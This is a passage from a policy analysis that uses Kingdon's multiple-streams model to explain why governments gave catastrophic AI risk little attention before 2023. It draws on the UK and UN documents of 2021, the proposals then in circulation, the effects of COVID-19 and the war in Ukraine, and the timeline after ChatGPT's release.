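| Transformative | Fairness and bias; human and civil rights; inequality and inclusion; value alignment; vulnerable populations |

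The most common problem was "realising benefits", the danger that the country would fail to gain from AI. The four most common problems made up 44 per cent of those mentioned, while all five transformative problems made up about 16 per cent. The imbalance was greater among the focusing events and indicators that draw attention to problems. Almost 96 per cent of focusing events and 84 per cent of indicators were traditional. Schiff defined focusing events broadly, including technical advances and victories at games, so the small number of disasters doesn't fully explain why so few focusing events were transformative.

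Ethics was used to frame AI in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation, which was used in 59. But innovation was the leading frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Agencies tended to raise ethical concerns in introductions and mission statements and to say less about them when discussing specific measures.

Catastrophic risk is not among the sixteen problems. Safety, misuse and value alignment come closest, but agencies usually discussed safety in terms of economic or strategic goals. The list alone does not prove that officials never raised the subject, because Schiff kept only problems that came up more than once per document on average. But Schiff also coded expressions of expert concern, and found that warnings like those of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present". One person did all the coding, and the study leaves out congressional hearings and private meetings, where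 people may have spoken more freely. Still, the government itself chose these documents to represent its AI policy.

### Two exceptions in 2021

Two official documents published in September 2021 did discuss extreme risks. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was mostly about investment, skills and making Britain an "AI superpower", but in a short passage near the end the government wrote that it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and "non-aligned" means that its aims differ from people's. Earlier in the document, the government acknowledged that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but denied that only people on the fringes of the field were worried, linking to a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article about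 existential risk from AI.

In the same passage, the government put its "first focus" on the economic and social effects of existing systems, though it thought it critical to watch how the technology developed. The chapter on governance ended with ten actions, and the last two dealt with long-term risk. The ninth was to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term AI safety, including how much technical expertise the government had. The tenth was to work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Elsewhere the government promised to set up horizon scanning for AI safety within six months, but put the work on catastrophic risk in its slowest category, twelve months and beyond.

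Ten months later, the UK Government published the first annual progress report, the AI Action Plan, as its *National AI Strategy* (2022). The report covered scholarships, visas, a database of crops, a standard for algorithmic transparency and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, but did not mention AGI, catastrophic risk or long-term AI safety. Some of the promised work may have gone on in private, especially where the security services were involved, but ministers evidently did not think it worth including among their achievements.

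The second document was the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), in which Secretary-General António Guterres gave member states the recommendations they had requested on current and future challenges. In a section on major risks, he wrote that some were "even existential", starting with nuclear weapons, and that technological advances, climate change and diseases spreading from animals had made such risks more likely. His examples of what might come next included a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack and, lastly, "technological or scientific developments gone awry" without effective ethical and regulatory limits.

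AI would fit that description, but Guterres did not name it there. Elsewhere in the report, he discussed AI without connecting it to existential risk. He treated it as something for governments to regulate in line with "shared global values" under a proposed Global Digital Compact, an agreement on principles for the internet and digital technology. He also called for international limits on lethal autonomous weapons.

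People who worked on existential risk were nevertheless delighted. finm and ab (2021) described the UN's interest as "unexpectedly strong" in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, written for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Their surprise suggests that they had come to expect little.

In his report, Guterres proposed a separate report on global risks every five years, an emergency platform to bring leaders together in a major crisis, and a Summit of the Future. He wanted governments to hold the summit in September 2023, but they held it a year later. By the end of 2022, his report had not led governments to agree on anything about catastrophic AI risk.

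Neither document counts as the first step on the diplomatic agenda, which is a mention in a text that governments have agreed together. The British strategy was one government's policy, and *Our Common Agenda* was the work of the Secretary-General and his staff. Still, they show that the idea had reached people close to power by 2021. In Britain it was even on a list of actions, which suggests that ignorance of the warnings is not the whole explanation. COVID-19 and later the war in Ukraine also took up the same officials' time.

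### Were officials right to put present harms first?

Governments arguably had good reason to focus on existing harms. Faulty face matches had real victims, such as people whom the police wrongly arrested, and regulators could apply existing laws on discrimination and privacy. Catastrophic AI risk had no victims and no agreed probability. Experts had published ethical principles and other proposals, but it was far from clear what a regulator in 2018 should require of a company to prevent the loss of control of a machine that did not exist.

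Officials also had reason to be sceptical about forecasts. The UK Government recalled in its strategy that researchers had been promising dramatic advances since the 1950s, which had "perpetually remained 'about 20 years away'". The best-known systems of the late 2010s were also narrow. AlphaGo, for example, was better at Go than any human but could do nothing else.

In its July 2022 paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport asked regulators to concentrate on serious concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks", arguing that unnecessary rules would discourage innovation and that a fixed list of risks would soon go out of date. The department was thinking of ordinary commercial uses and did not discuss AGI, so this was not a considered rejection of the warnings. But it also wanted "clear evidence of real risk", which may not be available for an unprecedented catastrophe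 until it happens.

These arguments justify putting present harms first, but they don't justify ignoring possible dangers, because monitoring those takes few resources and doesn't require a government to regulate anybody. Britain's ministers had accepted this in 2021, when they promised to attend to both.

The case for waiting was also weaker in 2022 than in 2016. Four months before the release of ChatGPT, the department used large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, as examples in its own paper. It noted that they could produce stories and detailed images from a short instruction, with almost no supervision. It listed the risks as breaches of privacy and security, harmful language and the repetition of biases. It also imagined a start-up that wanted to use such a model to give legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. It saw the company's difficulty as uncertainty about the cost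 of complying with regulation.

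## Which proposals were ready before 2023, and who promoted them?

Diplomats had been negotiating about AI for several years before 2023, mostly under the heading of "ethical" or "trustworthy" AI. They had a good deal to show for it:

- In May 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI, one of which is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also list recommendations to invest in research, prepare for changes in the labour market and cooperate internationally.
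- A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.
- In June 2020 a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to promote responsible use of the technology. It soon had 18 countries and the European Union as members.
- In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time.
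- Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. They agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but had not started negotiating a treaty by the end of 2022.

Ulnicane and colleagues explain this activity largely by how widely AI affects human life. They add that international organisations promoted the subject, and that hype and high expectations helped to mobilise policymakers. Their account fits Kingdon's model easily. In the problem stream, people worried about jobs, fairness and privacy, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused social media data, made the subject seem urgent. The policy stream was full of ethical guidelines for AI written by companies, charities and public bodies. A review of 84 sets of guidelines found that many shared five principles (transparency,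 fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy). In the politics stream, leaders wanted their countries to be ahead in AI and to have a say in its rules. When Emmanuel Macron announced in 2018 that France would become a world leader in AI, he also proposed an international panel on the subject.

Policy entrepreneurs had coupled all three streams for AI ethics by 2019. The OECD, which Ulnicane and colleagues credit with putting AI in front of political leaders, can reasonably be counted among these entrepreneurs. Before 2023, therefore, the streams were uncoupled only for catastrophic risk, not for AI in general.

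Ethical principles had the advantage of committing governments to little. The 84 sets of guidelines differed widely on what the shared principles meant and how to apply them, and Ulnicane and colleagues found that governments preferred guidelines to regulation.

GPAI began as a more demanding idea. According to *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, France and Canada first imagined it as an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Luke Kemp and other researchers supported the idea, and in 2019 they sent a UN panel on digital cooperation a proposal for a body that would measure, track and forecast progress in AI. It would publish a full assessment every three years and quicker ones on special topics. That might have given governments the indicators they lacked, but the partnership that governments launched was meant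 to guide the adoption of AI instead.

### Proposals for preventing a catastrophe

By 2023, people had been suggesting ways to prevent an AI catastrophe for about twenty years. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) lists regulation, university review boards, more money for safety research, and a moratorium on AGI research, which the computer scientist Bill Joy called for in 2000. Some writers wanted worldwide surveillance to catch rogue projects, and in 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a limited AI could do the monitoring.

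The most popular international idea was an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In the legal scholar Reinmar Nindler's version, the agency would write safety protocols and could, in extreme cases, resort to force authorised by the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so the Council seems unlikely to act against either. Grant Wilson's 2013 version was a treaty on emerging technologies in general. If a body of experts found that a line of research gave "reasonable grounds for concern", states would have to regulate or temporarily suspend it.

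Other proposals were more modest. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should build their own systems for measuring what AI can do and how it affects society. British researchers wanted governments to promise one another not to put AI in charge of nuclear command and control, because automation could make an accidental launch more likely.

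Two further ideas were in circulation but far from finished. One was to have developers tell governments about any training run above a certain size. Training a big model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the computing power involved is fairly easy to measure. In 2020 researchers led by Miles Brundage of OpenAI suggested that a company try measuring the computing power behind a single project in detail, which is far short of a reporting rule. The other idea was to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, only began work on such tests in 2022.

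Kingdon's criteria for survival give a rough idea of how each proposal would have fared in 2022. The last column combines his two political criteria, which are public acceptability and the likely response of elected leaders.

| Proposal | Technical feasibility | Cost | Fit with specialists' values | Likely political support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on AGI research | Low: very hard to verify | High, in lost benefits | Low | Very low |
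| International agency with inspectors | Low: no agreement on what to inspect | High | Mixed | Low |
| Scientific panel | Fair: experts disagreed and companies held much of the data | Low | High | Fair |
| No AI in nuclear command | Fair: easy to promise, hard to check | Almost nil | High | Fair |
| Government monitoring of AI progress | High | Low | High | Fair; good in Britain |
| Reporting of large training runs | Fair: measurable, but with no agreed threshold | Low | Mixed | Untested |
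| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Low, but improving | Moderate | High | Untested |

The scientific panel may deserve a lower feasibility rating. A critic cited by the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the UN's climate panel, and AI had nothing comparable. The agency's low rating is easier to defend. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have heavily criticised the comparison with the IAEA. Some researchers expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. There is also evidence that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards for AI, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

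The proposals that score well are mostly things one government could do alone. Those that needed an international agreement had hardly been developed. In November 2023, Miotti and Wasil could still write in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) that there had been "few attempts to draft concrete proposals". The three treaty-style proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives as examples all date from 2023 or later. Lewis Ho and colleagues worked out designs for several possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which appeared in July of that year.

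### Why the specialists had no favourite

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue in *Who Is a Stream* that different groups of people work in each of Kingdon's streams. An epistemic community is a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem. An instrument constituency is a group that promotes a particular policy tool, almost regardless of the problem. Emissions trading has had such a constituency of academics, consultants, officials and business people, who agree on the tool without necessarily agreeing on why it is needed.

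By 2022 catastrophic AI risk had an epistemic community but hardly any instrument constituencies. The community's members agreed that there was a danger but disagreed about what governments should do. Muehlhauser, who was in charge of AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, recalled in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* having written, about two years earlier, that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome.

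The problem remained in late 2022. That October and November, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) sent 229 people who knew the field a survey, reported in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, that asked how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals. They received 107 replies. The length of the list suggests that ideas were plentiful, but the policy stream is supposed to reduce them to a few that specialists are willing to back, and it had not done so here. MichaelA and MaxRa still described the lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

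Researchers were also split between those who worried about AI's present harms and those who worried about its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, thought that both sides exaggerated the split, but that it could still do damage because policymakers might come to see a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left behind a caricature of the field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s did better. They kept to a few agreed goals, cultivated officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms control treaty.

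Stix and Maas proposed a remedy from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people who cannot settle a disagreement of principle agree on what to do about an urgent practical question without agreeing on why. For example, both camps could support norms that made researchers consider misuse before publishing. Some would support them out of concern about criminals and disinformation, and others out of concern about what might follow from developing very advanced AI in the open.

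They acknowledged that such an agreement has drawbacks. It may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, or only add vague principles to the many that already existed for AI.

This remedy seems a sensible way to get policies adopted, but it is less suited to getting catastrophic risk onto an agenda. Governments that adopt a safety measure because they are worried about faulty products don't need to mention catastrophe. For example, anyone who feared losing control of AI could support the OECD's principle on safety, but governments could also sign it without considering that danger. The remedy also doesn't help with measures such as an inspection agency, which make little sense to people who think a catastrophe is far-fetched.

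Stix and Maas also warned of a "closing window of opportunity". They meant that ideas about AI would gradually become harder to change, which happens much more slowly than one of Kingdon's windows closes.

### Advice from the model itself

Perry and Uuk complained in 2019 that people writing about AI risk paid little attention to how governments make policy. Researchers asked what the dangers were and what should be done, but seldom whether a legislature would pass their proposal or how much of it would remain afterwards. Goertzel's surveillance system was one of their examples. A government would have to adopt it and officials would have to run it, and over time they might well start using it for something else.

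They wanted a new field of research on these questions, and used Kingdon's model to show what the field might cover. They argued that the criteria for an idea's survival greatly reduce the number of useful ideas. Policy windows open rarely, so advocates should ask how many chances they are likely to get. Few members of the public have a reason to organise around a danger that seems remote and abstract. Advocates might therefore do well to work on AI's nearer problems first, to build the trust and contacts they would need later.

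This was good advice, but Perry and Uuk get one part of the model backwards. They describe entrepreneurs as joining the streams to open a window, whereas for Kingdon an event opens the window and entrepreneurs then have a short time to use it. An advocate who believed their version might work on creating an opportunity when it would be better to prepare for one. Perry and Uuk also say they had not considered whether the model applies to international governance, where several of the boldest proposals would have had to succeed.

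### Who was talking to officials?

The clearest evidence of softening up comes from Britain. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into how the government plans for risks, proposed small units across Whitehall to deal with extreme risks. The AI unit would have three officials and cost about £260,000 a year. Another, in the Foreign Office, might call for a "Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity". The submission is also a clear example of policy entrepreneurship, since Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million to the whole scheme and that about 20 experts were interested in working on it.

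*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) revived many of these ideas in June 2021, again with cost estimates. Tracking progress in AI would cost £600,000 a year, and bringing more technical experts into government £1.5 million. The most expensive AI-related proposal, at £35 million a year, would give researchers free computing power for safety work and other socially useful projects. Baroness Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's national security committee, wrote in support that many of the proposals would be "a rounding error" in a government spending review. Wera Hobhouse, an MP, called the plan "an idea whose time has come", a phrase Kingdon distrusted.

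People with government experience wrote the report. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, Angus Mercer had worked for the international development secretary, and Sophie Dannreuther had been a consultant in the Cabinet Office. Mercer and Dannreuther now ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that published it. The contributors on AI included Jade Leung, who worked on policy at OpenAI, and Whittlestone. In February 2022, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) made the case again, and such repetition is typical of softening up.

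*Future Proof* may have had some influence on government policy. Three months after it appeared, ministers promised in the National AI Strategy to monitor AI progress and look into catastrophic risks. The timing is consistent with the report having persuaded them but doesn't prove it, and they left the work on catastrophic risks out of their progress report the following year.

Contacts elsewhere were weaker or concerned other subjects. Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while writing with Maas, but that group worked mainly on ethics and trustworthy AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, worked with activists and lawyers on autonomous weapons, where talks were already under way. Kemp and his colleagues did propose their panel to the UN. These contacts did not amount to years of discussion with the people who prepare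 summits or negotiate treaties. By the end of 2022, some British officials had heard the cheap domestic proposals several times from people they had reason to trust, but the international proposals were still mostly in journal articles.

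## Did COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine crowd the issue out?

COVID-19 spread in early 2020, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. During these years a few officials were starting to write about catastrophic AI risk, but governments reached no agreements on it. One might suspect that the two crises crowded the issue out. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the general argument that pressing issues can divert attention from long-term ones, citing countries' reactions to COVID-19 as an example.

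Governments can attend to only so much at once, and in 2020 the pandemic took up most of their attention. But the pandemic and the war in Ukraine could have kept catastrophic AI risk off the agenda only if it would otherwise have been heading there.

### How much fits on a diplomatic agenda?

The best evidence that international agendas have limited room comes from *Stability and change in international policy-making*, by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues. They collected 18,523 decisions and resolutions that five organisations adopted between 1980 and 2015. More than half came from the UN General Assembly, and the rest came from the European Union, the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. The researchers used a computer to sort the texts into 16 topics by keyword, then measured the yearly change in attention to each topic.

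All five agendas stayed much the same most of the time and occasionally shifted dramatically. If these organisations had adjusted smoothly to events, most of the changes would have been moderate. The pattern was stronger where demanding voting rules, a large membership or disagreement among members made decisions harder to reach.

This supports the idea that attention is scarce, but it weakens the case for blaming the crises. The wait for a new subject at the UN is likely to be long even in quiet years, because the 193 members disagree about a great deal.

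The UN's meetings in September 2020 are a small example of how issues get dropped when time is short. Leaders recorded speeches for the General Debate, the annual round in which each country sets out its concerns, and many also recorded a speech of about three minutes for the UN's 75th anniversary. Digital Watch's *Digital on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 75th session* (2020) found that 76 of 176 General Debate statements mentioned digital issues (43 per cent), but only 17 of the 113 anniversary speeches did (15 per cent). The comparison isn't clean, because the anniversary was a subject in itself, but many leaders evidently mentioned technology if they had time.

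### Three versions of the claim

The simplest version of the crowding-out explanation is that leaders had no time. A president dealing with lockdowns or arms deliveries is unlikely to take up a new subject. If this is right, AI should have faded from speeches and communiqués when each crisis was at its worst and returned as it eased. It should also have appeared in them, or been about to, before the crises began.

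Alternatively, the officials who would have handled AI may have been busy with the pandemic or the war. If so, the signs would be below the level of leaders, in postponed negotiations, missed deadlines and reports that stopped appearing. Leaders might even have kept talking about AI while no officials were working on it.

The crises may instead have destroyed the trust that cooperation needs. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that coordination on AI might become much harder if major powers went to war, or even if their relations worsened. If the problem was lost trust rather than lost attention, allies would keep working together on AI, while governments on opposite sides would stop agreeing about it until relations improved.

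### What leaders talked about

Digital Watch, an observatory run by the training organisation Diplo, has analysed the General Debate since 2017. Its researchers sort the statements by digital policy issue, including cybersecurity, internet access and AI, and count the speakers who raise at least one. Digital Watch (2023) reports that the number rose from 47 in 2017 to 84 in 2019, then fell for the first time in 2020.

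The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes two national series that are useful for comparison. One counts laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" in 128 countries, and the other lists the national AI strategies that governments have released.

| Year | General Debate speakers raising digital issues | AI-related laws passed | National AI strategies released |
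|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 84 | 12 | 24 |
| 2020 | 76 | 26 | 14 |
| 2021 | 83 | 30 | 14 |
| 2022 | 92 | 39 | 6 |
| 2023 | 94 | 28 | 8 |

The leaders' version predicts the dip in 2020. The United Nations (2020) called the coronavirus the dominant theme of that year's debate. The war did not cause a similar dip. Seven months after the invasion, more speakers raised digital issues than in any earlier year of the series, although Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022) noted that the war and the climate, food and energy crises made the statements gloomy.

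Counting speakers does not measure how much they said. Digital Watch's *Digital @ UNGA 76* (2021) reported that leaders had talked very little about technology that year, yet the observatory's later series counts 83 speakers who mentioned it in 2021, seven more than in 2020. Presumably many of them did so only in passing. The pandemic may therefore have reduced attention to digital subjects for two years rather than one.

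"Digital issues" is also a much broader category than AI. AP's *AI is on the world's mind* reported that three speakers raised AI in the General Debate in 2017 and more than 20 did in 2023. (Digital Watch found that AI featured prominently in 39 speeches in 2023, so the total depends heavily on who is counting.) Speakers raised AI occasionally in the years between. In 2019 Slovenia quoted estimates that AI would do as much as 80 per cent of future work, according to Digital Watch's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 74th session* (2019). In 2020 Romania, Slovenia and the Holy See wanted AI to be human-centred and ethical. In 2022 the Philippines asked for rules against turning AI into a weapon, while Rwanda thought it might help with peacebuilding. Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) listed these two among the few countries that mentioned AI in 2022.

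AI was a minor theme before the pandemic and remained one in 2022, even though digital issues as a whole had more than recovered by then. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine crowded the issue out. Catastrophic risk hardly came up, with the possible exception of Boris Johnson's 2019 reference to "pink-eyed terminators".

Summit communiqués show a similar pattern. According to *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, an article in a volume for the Évian summit, G7 leaders have covered these subjects at every summit since 2009 except in 2010, 2012 and 2020. The pandemic kept the leaders from holding their usual summit in 2020, but the other two gaps came years before it. The G20's attention has swung even more. The Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 performance on the digital economy* counts 5,029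 words on the digital economy from the 2017 summit in Hamburg and 1,420 from the next one, in Buenos Aires. That drop also came before the pandemic, and it coincided with a change of host.

National parliaments talked less about AI in the year of the invasion. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted mentions of "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the published parliamentary proceedings of 81 countries. Mentions fell 13 per cent, from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022. The war may have contributed to this. But the following year's edition, which covered 80 countries and revised the 2022 figure to 1,247, counted 2,175 mentions in 2023, when the war was still going on.

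The number of AI laws rose every year from 2019 to 2022, which also seems to count against crowding out, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of these laws barely concern AI. One from 2022 set up a "Creative Industries Park" in Kyrgyzstan. Laws also take time to pass, so those passed in 2020 partly reflect legislators' concerns in 2019. The fall in new national strategies after 2019 could be a sign of distraction, but many of the keenest governments had already released their first national strategy by then.

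### What officials got done

Officials kept working on AI during the pandemic. Governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 and adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. In *Remarks by H.E. Mr. Abdulla Shahid*, the President of the General Assembly praised UNESCO for a two-year process, nearly all of which must have taken place during the pandemic. The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022) records that G20 leaders promised at the summit to advance their AI principles. UN staff also kept up their annual survey of the UN's AI projects, and ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022) lists an edition for every year from 2018 to 2023.

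The pandemic led officials working on technology to focus on using it to cope with the emergency and on who lacked access to it. In 2020 Saudi Arabia, as G20 president, hosted a dialogue on "trustworthy AI in pandemic response", according to the ministers' statement in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. In April 2021 the United Nations held a one-day debate on the digital divide, which had become more pressing because schools and offices had moved online.

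The claim is more convincing for officials who dealt with emergencies and security. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government gave the work on catastrophic AI risks partly to the security services and the armed forces. Five months later, they had a war in Europe to deal with. This might help explain why ministers left the subject out of their progress report in July 2022. But ministers had put the work in their slowest category before Russia invaded, so the war may have delayed it but didn't cause its low priority.

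### Could rival governments have trusted one another?

Relations between the United States and China matter most here, and they were already bad before the pandemic. In September 2019 Guterres warned the General Assembly that the two largest economies were creating "two separate and competing worlds", each with its own internet and AI capacities.

COVID-19 made this worse, as the two governments quarrelled over where the virus had come from and who was to blame. Later setbacks had other causes. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Two months later, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It would probably have wanted these restrictions even without the war in Ukraine, because it was concerned about China's military use of AI.

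Allies kept cooperating, as the trust version predicts. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States included AI in their AUKUS security partnership, and a new US–EU council on trade and technology met for the first time. Worries about China partly motivated both arrangements, so rivalry also gave governments a reason for AI diplomacy, though this kind of diplomacy was unlikely to lead to an agreement with Beijing.

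The war in Ukraine widened the gap between Russia and the West, and the findings of Lundgren and colleagues suggest that this should have made it harder for the UN to take up new issues. But Russia is not one of the leading AI powers. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, in the second year of the war, at a summit Russia did not attend. In September 2023, according to the World Economic Forum (2023), the war again dominated Eastern European leaders' speeches at the UN, but 39 speeches in the same debate featured AI. A year later, when there were also wars in Gaza and Sudan, Just Security still described AI as a key topic of the UN's high-level week.

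A declaration, however, requires little trust. Governments that accept binding limits on AI must either trust the others to comply or be able to check that they do. Distrust could therefore have prevented a binding decision in 2022, and can still prevent one, without stopping governments from meeting to discuss the risk.

### No leader had taken it up

The politics stream also lacked an elected backer, which Herweg and colleagues consider necessary. Before 2023, no head of government seems to have actively promoted work on catastrophic AI risk. Emmanuel Macron had promoted an international panel on AI, but as part of a plan to make France a leader in the technology. Guterres had written about existential risks without naming AI as one.

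A lack of new leaders doesn't explain this either. Joe Biden became president in January 2021, Germany and Japan changed leaders later that year, and Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 alone. Kingdon would expect such changes to open political windows, but advocates of work on catastrophic AI risk had no elected leader ready to use them.

Britain in 2021 is perhaps the best case for crowding out. It held the G7 presidency, hosting the leaders at Carbis Bay in June, and hosted the UN climate conference in November. Between the two, it published the strategy that mentioned "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". In a calmer year, the prime minister's staff might have suggested AI safety as a subject for the summit, but the leaders had vaccines, economic recovery and climate change to discuss. This assumes that Johnson would have wanted to raise it, and a short passage in one strategy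 is weak evidence of that.

The wish for growth probably did more than either crisis to keep leaders from taking up the issue. A government whose main worry about AI is having too little of it will be wary of rules that might slow AI down. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same obstacles more than two years after the Bletchley summit. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, other governments are betting on AI for growth, and international institutions cannot enforce what they agree. These observations concern a later period, but they count against the crowding-out claim because the obstacles have outlasted the pandemic.

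Politicians had little reason to think that voters wanted anything different. The five speeches from 2022 that Stanford HAI quotes are about ordinary concerns, and none of the speakers mentioned losing control of AI. A British MP worried about automated decisions that discriminate, and a Japanese legislator worried about companies and governments scoring individuals. Zambia's environment minister told the National Assembly about using AI to forecast the weather. Five speeches are very weak evidence of public opinion, however.

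### The pandemic also helped

COVID-19 probably did more than anything else in these years to make governments take extreme risks seriously. Scientists had warned about a pandemic for decades, and most governments had prepared badly. Afterwards, it was harder to dismiss a danger just because it had not happened yet. The Indian Ocean tsunami had drawn attention to climate migration in a similarly indirect way.

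Advocates made use of the pandemic. Ord and his colleagues published *Future Proof* in June 2021, while Britain was still coming out of lockdown. *Our Common Agenda*, which has a section on major risks, was Guterres's response to a request UN members made in their anniversary declaration of September 2020. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, including those from emerging technologies. Britain also set up the Vaccine Taskforce during the pandemic, a small expert body that ministers used as a template for their work on AI in 2023.

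Some of this would have happened anyway. The date of the UN's anniversary was fixed, and Ord had finished *The Precipice* before the pandemic started. The new interest was also weaker among powerful governments than the documents suggest. Digital Watch found that 47 of the 190 UN members that spoke in the 2022 General Debate mentioned *Our Common Agenda*. Most of them were interested in UN reform, multilateral cooperation and sustainable development. Among G20 members, only Japan, South Africa and the European Union expressed support for it.

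### If neither crisis had happened

Even if there had been no pandemic or invasion and leaders had had plenty of time between 2020 and 2022, the problem stream would still have lacked an indicator of catastrophic AI risk and an event to draw attention to it. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020, and it impressed specialists, but the company limited access and most people had no chance to try it.

The policy stream would not have been ready either. The proposals for reducing catastrophic risk that scored best on Kingdon's criteria were mostly measures one country could take alone, and in late 2022 specialists still had no clear favourites among the proposals. The crises can't easily explain this, because people who wrote about AI policy still had time to do so. Stanford HAI followed 55 American organisations and found only a slight dip in their AI policy papers between 2020 and 2021. The organisations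 published 284 in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2018.

Without COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, governments might have done a little more about catastrophic AI risk in those three years. The British government might have started its work on catastrophic risks sooner, and a sympathetic official might have got a sentence into a communiqué. But without COVID-19 there would also have been less interest in extreme risks, and perhaps no *Future Proof*. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger, but neither looks large enough to have brought governments together on catastrophic AI risk before 2023.

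The crises can explain smaller things, such as the dip in digital subjects at the UN in 2020 and possibly some of the delay in Britain. They may also have affected how governments would have responded to a sudden event. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in March 2020, leaders around the world were closing schools and would probably have left it to their technology ministers. When it came out in November 2022, COVID-19 was taking up much less of their time.

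## What opened the window in 2023?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments again had room on their agendas for new subjects, but catastrophic AI risk was not yet one of them. Six months later, the British prime minister was discussing "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies. Explanations of this change depend a good deal on the order of events.

| Date | Event |
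|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| 29 March | British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit |
| 1 May | Newspapers report that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
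| 19–21 May | G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives publish a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

Unlike GPT-3, ChatGPT was free and anyone could talk to it. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, and Ritchie and colleagues call it the fastest-growing app in history. They also note that it could attempt a wide range of tasks.

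Journalists began writing more about AI as soon as ChatGPT was released. On the news sites sampled for *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month in the six months before the release to 842 a month afterwards. The increase was about tenfold on five Indian sites that had barely covered AI before. Some of the new articles were about AI in general, so the interest went beyond the chatbot.

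Officials said little new about catastrophe in these first months. EU member states had agreed by late 2022 that providers of general-purpose AI should have some legal obligations. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* places this agreement around the time ChatGPT was becoming famous, so the negotiations behind it must have started earlier. In Britain, Sunak had been prime minister for five weeks when ChatGPT came out, and he was mainly looking for economic growth.

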